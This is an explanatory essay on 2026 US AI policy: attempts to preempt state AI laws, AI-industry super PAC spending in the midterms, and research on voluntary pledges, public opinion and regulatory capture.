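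A president can't cancel a state law by executive order; that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The order relied partly on the argument that states were unconstitutionally regulating commerce beyond their borders, and that argument has become harder to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. The Court ruled that a law that treats local and outside businesses alike isn't invalid just because it has large effects elsewhere. SB 53 also applies equally to developers inside and outside California.

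The threat to withhold money could still discourage a state from passing a new law, regardless of how a court would rule on an existing one. Supporters of preemption also kept trying in Congress. In a June 2026 statement carried by Common Dreams' *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026), the advocacy group Demand Progress complained that Trump and congressional leaders were again pushing a bill to stop states and cities from enforcing AI laws. In November Amodei still described preemption as "hotly debated", and the frontier AI laws in California and New York had survived every attempt to override them.

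### Who paid for the campaign

In August 2025, the month after the Senate vote, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. One arm, Think Big, backs Democrats and another, American Mission, backs Republicans. A third, Building the Future, joined late in the campaign to help candidates who favor data centers. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that the writer Molly White builds from official filings, describes the network's main aim as a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, adds a second aim of punishing the legislators who push such rules.

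By early December 2026 the network's filings showed $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million spent to support or oppose candidates in 50 races. About 93% of the money came from Andreessen Horowitz, which gave $50 million, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million. The Brockmans gave as individuals, so the filings don't show OpenAI itself paying. But Brockman also signed the White House accord for OpenAI, so he had promised voluntary controls for his company while paying for a campaign against state laws. Ron Conway of SV Angel, who organized the 2024 open letter about building AI responsibly, gave $500,000.

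Leading the Future's lead committee began 2026 with $39.3 million, according to its first-quarter *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). It then received $25 million from a company belonging to Andreessen Horowitz. The filing attributes half of that money to Marc Andreessen and half to Ben Horowitz. The committee gave $10 million to other political committees, bought no campaign advertising itself, and ended March with $51.1 million.

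The official totals are lower than the network's own figure. In April Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Part of the gap may be money given to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. The spending is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, which found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

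The Public First network was set up to counter Leading the Future and supports stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads its Democratic arm, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, leads its Republican arm. Citation Needed's *Networks* names Anthropic as the chief funder and puts the network's election spending at $20.8 million by July. Its three super PACs had reported raising only $9.2 million by then. The gap is probably due to reporting deadlines, since groups must report large advertising purchases within a day or two but disclose their donors later.

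Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind these super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections, and that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. Such a restriction has limited force, because a group can use the restricted money for its other work and move its remaining funds into campaigns. Citation Needed also notes the suspicion that Anthropic is promoting rules that would help its business. Critics made the same charge of regulatory capture against the 2023 investors' pledge.

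Meta runs its own groups, which work mainly on state elections. Spending on those elections is harder to total because each state keeps its own records. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous tracker, had found only $1.9 million from Meta's groups by June 22.

By late June, groups favoring more safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million for groups favoring fewer, according to a Transformer count cited by Fortune (2026).

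### The campaign against Alex Bores

More than a third of that early money went into one Democratic primary, for New York's 12th congressional district in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee almost always wins in November. Bores was running in that primary and promised to do in Congress what he had done with the RAISE Act.

Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. Estimates of the spending in his favor depend on which groups are counted. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reports about $15 million from Public First. City & State (2026) reports around $18 million when a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen is included.

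The advertisement about a "chaotic patchwork" did concern AI law. Bores campaigned on the attack itself. In a statement quoted by Newsday, he said AI "megadonors" had pledged $10 million to stop him "because they were afraid" after he passed the country's strongest AI safety law. He denied that the race was a fight between two companies and called it a choice between regulating the powerful and leaving them alone.

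On June 23 Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, by 39.1% to 35.0%, according to Ainauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* describes his defeat as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race.

Bores had twice as much AI money behind him as against him, but his loss doesn't by itself show that Public First wasted its money or that Leading the Future spent well. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg also put $10 million into a super PAC for Lasher, who used to work for him, Gothamist reports. With that included, outside groups spent about $18 million to help Lasher or hurt Bores, close to what they spent to help Bores. Lasher also had the support of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman.

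The result does not show whether Leading the Future's advertisements hurt or helped Bores. They could have decided the race if they moved a little over 2% of voters from him to Lasher. But he also became nationally known as the network's main target, and partly for that reason attracted millions of dollars in spending from Public First.

The network also didn't get a congressman who shares its views, since Lasher campaigned on AI safety too. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found no sign that candidates would now avoid the subject. In an interview with The Intercept, Bores argued that the money had made AI a more prominent issue. He has an obvious reason to think so, but few voters would have heard of the RAISE Act without that money.

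### The November results

After June, Leading the Future became more cautious. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In total, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

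Some of the closer races went as follows, with figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
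| Florida 25th district | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

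Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The table only partly supports this, because Public First's candidates lost in Florida and Alabama. A candidate's party predicts these results better than which network backed the candidate. Every Republican in the table except Ricketts lost, in an election that gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress.

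AI mattered to some voters, though often because of data centers rather than frontier safety. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline", and Stan reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping several Democrats. A voter who objects to a data center's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion about whether states should regulate frontier models, so the results are weak evidence of public support for laws like SB 53.

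### Why win rates say little

A political group can improve its record by giving money to candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future is modeled, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by difficulty and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

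Leading the Future also won some early races that were never close. In Texas, a candidate who gets less than half the primary vote faces a runoff. Two candidates whom American Mission backed with $747,550 and $511,025 avoided one, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*.

The distortion can be large. Suppose a group backs 20 candidates, of whom 16 have a 95% chance of winning and four have a 50% chance, and its advertisements change nobody's vote. On average, about 17 of its candidates would still win (15.2 plus 2), a success rate of 86%.

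Losses can be misleading in the same way. If a group backs five candidates who each have a 30% chance of winning and its advertisements raise that to 40%, the spending has helped, but the group will still lose three of the five races on average. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to compare similar races with and without the spending, or show the advertisements only in randomly chosen places.

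Winning elections was only part of what the donors were paying for. A senator who has just seen a network spend $8.2 million on one state legislator may quietly drop an AI bill, and election results would not reflect that. The filings show that Leading the Future spent essentially all of its opposition money on Bores, which looks like an attempt to make an example of him. White argues that the power of the cryptocurrency groups rests largely on fear of such spending and that the November results weakened it. The same is probably true of Leading the Future, which beat Bores but lost its most expensive race in November. Sam Altman, whose company's president funded much of the network, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

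### The bills now in play

Anthropic's position on legislation changed over the year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that the company had backed transparency laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what the risks would look like. He now thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's. Under his proposal, a qualified outside body would test the most powerful models for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model with unacceptable risks. This substantially reversed Anthropic's position in 2024, when it asked California to limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred.

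Anthropic then circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. The draft was weaker than the proposal in Amodei's essay, which had called for the government either to do the testing itself or to authorize and inspect the private bodies that did. Under the draft, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), outside evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

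The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic had opposed the 2025 moratorium and helped to pass three of those states' laws. Anthropic replied that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. That may be true, since preemption clauses are hard to write and a few loose words can override laws that nobody meant to touch. But critics could judge only the draft's text, as a court would have.

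In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Models must go through testing and auditing.
3. Developers must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit must prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without people in charge.
5. The law must provide for pacing the frontier as a whole.

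The first two principles resemble parts of SB 1047, and the third would make mandatory what Anthropic had promised in September to do alone. The speed limit goes further than anything in the California or New York laws, because it would restrict research inside a company before there is a product to test. Amodei called the list an early outline, and legislators would still have to decide how to measure self-improvement and who would order a company to slow down.

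He was clearer on preemption than the October draft. He wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued. The last point answers Sacks's fear that licenses would replace liability. Mowshowitz agreed about both the floor and liability. He would let Congress override states on everyday matters such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety, but on frontier AI he would allow it only for the specific things a federal law already covers.

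Democrats take control of the House and Senate in January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, forecasts hearings and subpoenas on AI. Control of the committees and the floor will let Democrats block a bill that overrides state AI laws and offers nothing in return. Passing a strict bill of their own will be much harder, because most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

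Trump wants to override state AI laws, and many Democrats want federal duties for AI companies, so each side has something to trade. A compromise would probably combine some testing and reporting duties with some preemption, and the two sides would argue over how much of each to include. Until they agree, the state laws stay in force. Companies that want those laws removed therefore need a deal more than Democrats do, unless the executive order's task force can persuade a court to strike the laws down.

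## What research says about voluntary pledges, industry influence and later laws

A company that wants to avoid a law can lobby against it, or do part of what the law would require and hope that people lose interest in the rest. Researchers have long studied the second strategy, mostly in environmental policy. Some of their work implies that an investor who dislikes regulation could make it more likely by attacking a voluntary pledge.

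### Volunteering just enough

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that companies can discourage people from campaigning for a law by voluntarily providing part of what it would require. Supporters of a law must find each other, raise money, hire experts and pay lobbyists, and they will do so only if the law is worth more to them than the effort. If companies have already made some of the changes, the law would add less, and campaigning for it may no longer be worthwhile.

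The idea comes from theories about how a company keeps rivals out of its market, usually by making entry less attractive. For example, it might build a factory so large that a newcomer would struggle to sell anything. In politics, the company instead makes it more attractive to stay out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that citizens would gain 14 from a law and lose 10 by organizing for it. The companies can offer a pledge that gives citizens 5 of the 14.

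| | No pledge | Pledge worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What the law would add | 14 | 9 |
| Cost of organizing | 10 | 10 |
| Net gain from organizing | 4 | −1 |
| What citizens do | Organize and get the law | Stay at home |
| What citizens end up with | 4 | 5 |

Companies that knew these figures would offer only slightly more than 4, because any pledge worth more than 4 brings the gain from the law below 10. Citizens still end up slightly better off, since they get the benefit of the pledge without the cost of a campaign, and the companies avoid the rest of the law.

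If opponents defeat the pledge, the law is worth 14 again, so citizens organize and the companies face the full law. An investor in this situation who hates regulation should therefore want the pledge to succeed.

The result depends on how likely citizens are to win. The table assumes that they are certain to get the law if they organize. If they had only a 60% chance, organizing would bring them 8.4 on average, less than the 10 it costs, so they would not organize with or without a pledge. The companies would then have no reason to volunteer anything, and opponents could defeat a pledge without prompting a law. This case may describe Congress better than California.

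The example also assumes that companies keep the pledge. If citizens expect them to keep only half of it, the pledge is worth 2.5, the law would add 11.5, and citizens organize after all. This worry is realistic, since companies averaged 53% when Wang and colleagues scored them on the 2023 White House commitments. If citizens trust a pledge that companies then abandon, they get less than they expected and still have to pay for a campaign.

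A serious accident could suddenly raise the value of a law from 14 to 20. The law would then add 15 to a pledge worth 5, and the companies would have to offer a pledge worth more than 10 to keep citizens from pushing for the law.

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory with data on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases when the threat grew. This supports the claim that companies do more voluntarily when a law seems more likely. It is weaker evidence that the cuts prevented any laws. Conservation groups can also press companies directly, through boycotts or bad publicity, which may explain some of the cuts.

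*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a later model in which companies, activists and a regulator react to each other over time. In this model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Delay matters more for AI than for most industries if the signers of the July 2026 pacing statement are right about how fast AI may soon improve.

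### Experiments on pledges and public demand

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether voluntary programs reduce demand for laws. The researchers ran experiments on three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, government officials, and activists reached through the bird conservation group Audubon. The proposed rules covered six environmental issues and included a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drinks.

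Fairly modest voluntary programs made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. This is more surprising for officials and activists than for voters, since they follow the issues closely and might have recognized a weak promise.

Voluntary pledges reduced demand for a law most when every company in an industry joined. A prominent company's refusal could therefore weaken this effect even if the pledge survives. By this logic, the Paris Call should reduce demand for a law less without Google and Meta than it would have with them.

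The experiments measured what people said soon after learning about a program. In a real dispute, journalists and rival groups would spend months arguing about whether the program was any good. Officials answering a researcher also face none of the pressure from party leaders and donors that they face when voting. Most people already have some idea of what plastic waste does, but few can judge whether a company's test for biological weapons risks is adequate. That could make the public more willing to leave AI safety to the companies, or more suspicious of them.

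Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found in two studies that when companies announce they are adopting a practice, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, support for a law requiring it can increase, though the effect differed with people's political orientation. People might conclude that the companies have dealt with the problem, or the news might persuade them that there is a problem worth regulating.

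The two sets of results may differ because they concern different kinds of law. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than what companies had volunteered, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring what companies were already doing. A pledge may therefore raise support for a law that copies it and lower support for one that goes further. The studies differ too much in subjects and methods to establish this firmly, but it would fit California's experience, where a bill requiring companies to follow their own safety frameworks became law after a stricter bill had failed.

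### What people think about AI rules

Several surveys have asked who should regulate AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey that showed pairs of imaginary proposals to 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and worked at the national or international level, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

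People chose a proposal about 12 percentage points more often when it put safety first. Whether governments or companies were in charge made a difference of only about three points. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred governments, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference overall.

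American polls that ask people to choose between voluntary and mandatory rules find a much wider gap. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that voters preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute favors AI regulation, and at least one of its other questions described mandatory standards as preventing AI from creating bioweapons, which few people would oppose. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% said the rules AI companies have proposed for their industry are mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% said they are mainly meant to protect the public.

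The difference between three points and 38 is probably due in part to how the questions were worded. People who are asked whether companies should regulate themselves may say no on principle, yet accept company rules as part of a plan that puts safety first. Pledges could therefore still crowd out regulation, because they usually promise safety while leaving companies in charge.

But these surveys measured people's preferences and didn't test for crowding out, which would mean that a pledge changes those preferences. To test for that, a researcher could randomly assign people to hear about the White House accord or not, then ask everyone about a bill like Mark Warner's. A third group could hear about the accord and also learn that it has no penalties. If half of the public initially supported the bill, the researcher would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting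 a five-point change.

### From pledge to standard to law

Wildeford's account of airline safety describes how a voluntary practice becomes law. Egg regulation is a well-documented example because the law names the industry standard it copied.

United Egg Producers, an American trade group, publishes voluntary guidelines for keeping hens without cages. In 2015 McDonald's promised to use only cage-free eggs in the United States and Canada within ten years, and other large buyers made similar promises. In 2018 California's voters approved Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. Its minimum floor space per hen comes from the 2017 edition of the trade group's guidelines, which require between 1 and 1.5 square feet depending on the type of housing.

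The law also applied to farms that had ignored the guidelines, which could no longer sell their eggs in California even if they were located in another state. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld Proposition 12's rules on pork, and that decision now makes state AI laws easier to defend.

Californians had already voted in 2008 to give hens more room, so the egg industry's voluntary standard did not create the demand for a law. It did make the second law, Proposition 12, easier to write. Farms were already providing the space, so there was no need to work out how much a hen needs or persuade anyone that a farm could provide it.

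The model can represent this as a fall in the cost of organizing. Suppose the pledge is still worth 5 to citizens, but it also produces a standard and some evidence that the standard works, which reduces the cost of a campaign from 10 to 8. The law would add 9 and the campaign would cost 8, so citizens organize. With these numbers, they organize whenever the value of the pledge minus the organizing costs it saves them is less than 4.

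So a pledge is more likely to lead to a law if it produces a lot of usable information but solves little of the problem. A pledge that produces almost no information, such as the 2023 venture capital pledge with its promise of "appropriate transparency", does little to help a later campaign for a law. Opponents who fear that a pledge will lead to a law have most reason to object to its requirements to publish, even though those often cost less to meet than its requirements to act.

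### Two kinds of capture

People who accuse an industry of regulatory capture can mean that large companies want strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them or, conversely, that the industry weakens the rules for everyone. Sacks meant the first when he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting a cartel.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that each large technology company has a lot to gain or lose from the details of a law, while the harm from a bad law is spread thinly over millions of people who have little reason to fight it. Dickinson expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and concludes that courts should mostly apply existing law on harm, contracts and fraud to new technologies. A pledge can be one way to shape the rules. Dana and Nadler mention a theory in which a company adopts stricter practices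 than the law requires to trigger tougher regulation and raise its rivals' costs.

There is some evidence that AI companies have asked for rules that can keep competitors out. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that the government license the most powerful models. But Congress did not create a licensing system, and the main duties in California's and New York's laws fall only on developers with high revenue, which gives start-ups an advantage over OpenAI.

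Dickinson's remedy, legislative restraint, also works against only one kind of capture. It doesn't work when an industry wants weak rules or none, because restraint gives the industry that outcome.

The second version has more support from research on AI. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what capture would look like and how companies might achieve it. The experts worried mostly about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasized some goals at the expense of others. They mentioned these channels of influence most often:

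| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and other direct persuasion |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing researchers, for example through funding |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what officials learn about the technology |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious people |
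| Media capture | 7 | Shaping news coverage |

The number of experts who mentioned a channel is a poor guide to how well it works. The interviews also predate the super PACs of 2026, and experts might well mention campaign money more often in new interviews.

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analyzes 505 submissions to a 2020 European Commission consultation on AI, comparing what businesses wanted with what research institutes, labor unions, campaign groups and others wanted. All of them supported regulation in some form, but businesses worried less about AI's dangers and favored laxer rules. The gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries.

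A company can therefore truthfully say it supports regulation while trying to weaken the regulation being proposed. The study covered businesses of every kind, though, so it can't show whether the largest developers wanted something different from the rest. It also recorded what companies asked for, which they may not have got.

### Setting the agenda in the Senate

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines agenda-setting in six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted 15 hours of testimony into themes and identified three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

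The best evidence concerns the first idea. Altman told the senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer and deal with climate change, but said OpenAI's systems could not yet do so. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. On the second idea, Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach argues that a senator who thinks this way will not seriously consider a law to slow AI down.

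The evidence that senators got these ideas from industry is less convincing. Leach pairs a remark by Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same image. But the expression is common, and Booker, who spoke at the first hearing, could not have picked it up from Dally's testimony at the third.

Leach also gives inconsistent figures for the witnesses, counting 21 in all but later saying that ten of sixteen were from industry. Ten of 21 would be just under half, which hardly supports describing them as "overwhelmingly" from industry. The list also classes Yoshua Bengio as partly from industry, although Leach notes that Bengio signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

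The claim that AI cannot be stopped helps companies argue against slowing down, but people who want strict laws can believe it too. Blumenthal, for example, argued for regulation by comparing AI to a gold rush with too few law enforcers.

### Controlling the information

Regulators often depend on companies to explain the technology. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" to describe how well-funded participants gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than others can keep up with.

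Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in public comments to American federal agencies. They collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, removed short comments, duplicates and mass mailings, and extracted the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organizations cited significantly more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture.

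A company that can explain its concerns to an official in a meeting does not need many footnotes in its public comment. Citation counts are also weak evidence of which comments an agency acts on. Tran and colleagues describe other research that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, but also a study by Love of 854 federal rules that suggests otherwise. In Love's study, agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. They often cited comments that they then rejected, especially those from well-funded groups.

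Safety research can be a form of industry influence. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yew and Judge showing how technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favor AI companies. For example, a developer might design a test for dangerous abilities, publish its own good results and offer the test as an industry standard. A regulator with few experts could then adopt the test, in effect letting the developer decide what counts as safe.

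The egg standard took the same route, so the route alone is not a reason to object. Anyone with a tape measure can check how much floor space a hen has, and voters could see what they were approving. A test for whether an AI model might deceive its supervisors is much harder to judge, particularly if only the developer has full access to the model. A company's own safety standard deserves more trust if outsiders can run the test, criticize it and change the passing score.

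### Telling capture from sincere support

A law that matches what a company wanted is weak evidence of capture. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter on this point. The company may have been right, or the legislators may have reached the same view without its influence. To show capture, a researcher would need a reasonable idea of what would have served the public, evidence of what the company did, and some reason to think the law would have been different without that.

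A company's motives are hard to observe, but different motives should lead it to do different things.

| What to look at | Wants to shut out rivals | Wants weaker rules for all | Sincerely wants the law to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for small companies | Opposes them | Accepts them, and wants more | Accepts them where the risk is low |
| Audits and penalties | Accepts them if rivals can't afford them | Tries to remove them | Accepts them even when they are costly to itself |
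| Private lobbying | Asks for licenses and expensive tests | Asks for less than it supports in public | Asks for the same things as in public |
| After losing its lead | Loses interest in strict rules | Still wants weaker rules | Still supports the law |

Evidence about private lobbying would be the most useful and is the hardest to get. As with the EU code, a researcher would need to know who asked for each change and why the drafters made it. If several companies made the same request and legislators granted it only where the companies also offered a good argument, persuasion would explain the change better than pressure.

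If a leading developer supports a limit on the pace of AI development and still supports it after falling a year behind, a wish to protect its lead cannot explain that continued support. The company could still have other selfish reasons, such as wanting the new leader to slow down. Support for a rule that would cost the company more than its rivals is stronger evidence of sincerity.

Motives can also be mixed. The leaders of a safety-minded company may honestly believe that its methods are the best available and ask legislators to require them. That requirement could shut out rivals as effectively as a deliberate plan would, so legislators have to judge the rule itself, whatever the company intended.

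Internal documents could settle some of these questions. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced American tobacco companies to release millions of pages, which let researchers compare the companies' public statements about smoking with what their own scientists had told them. Current lawsuits against AI developers might eventually produce similar records.
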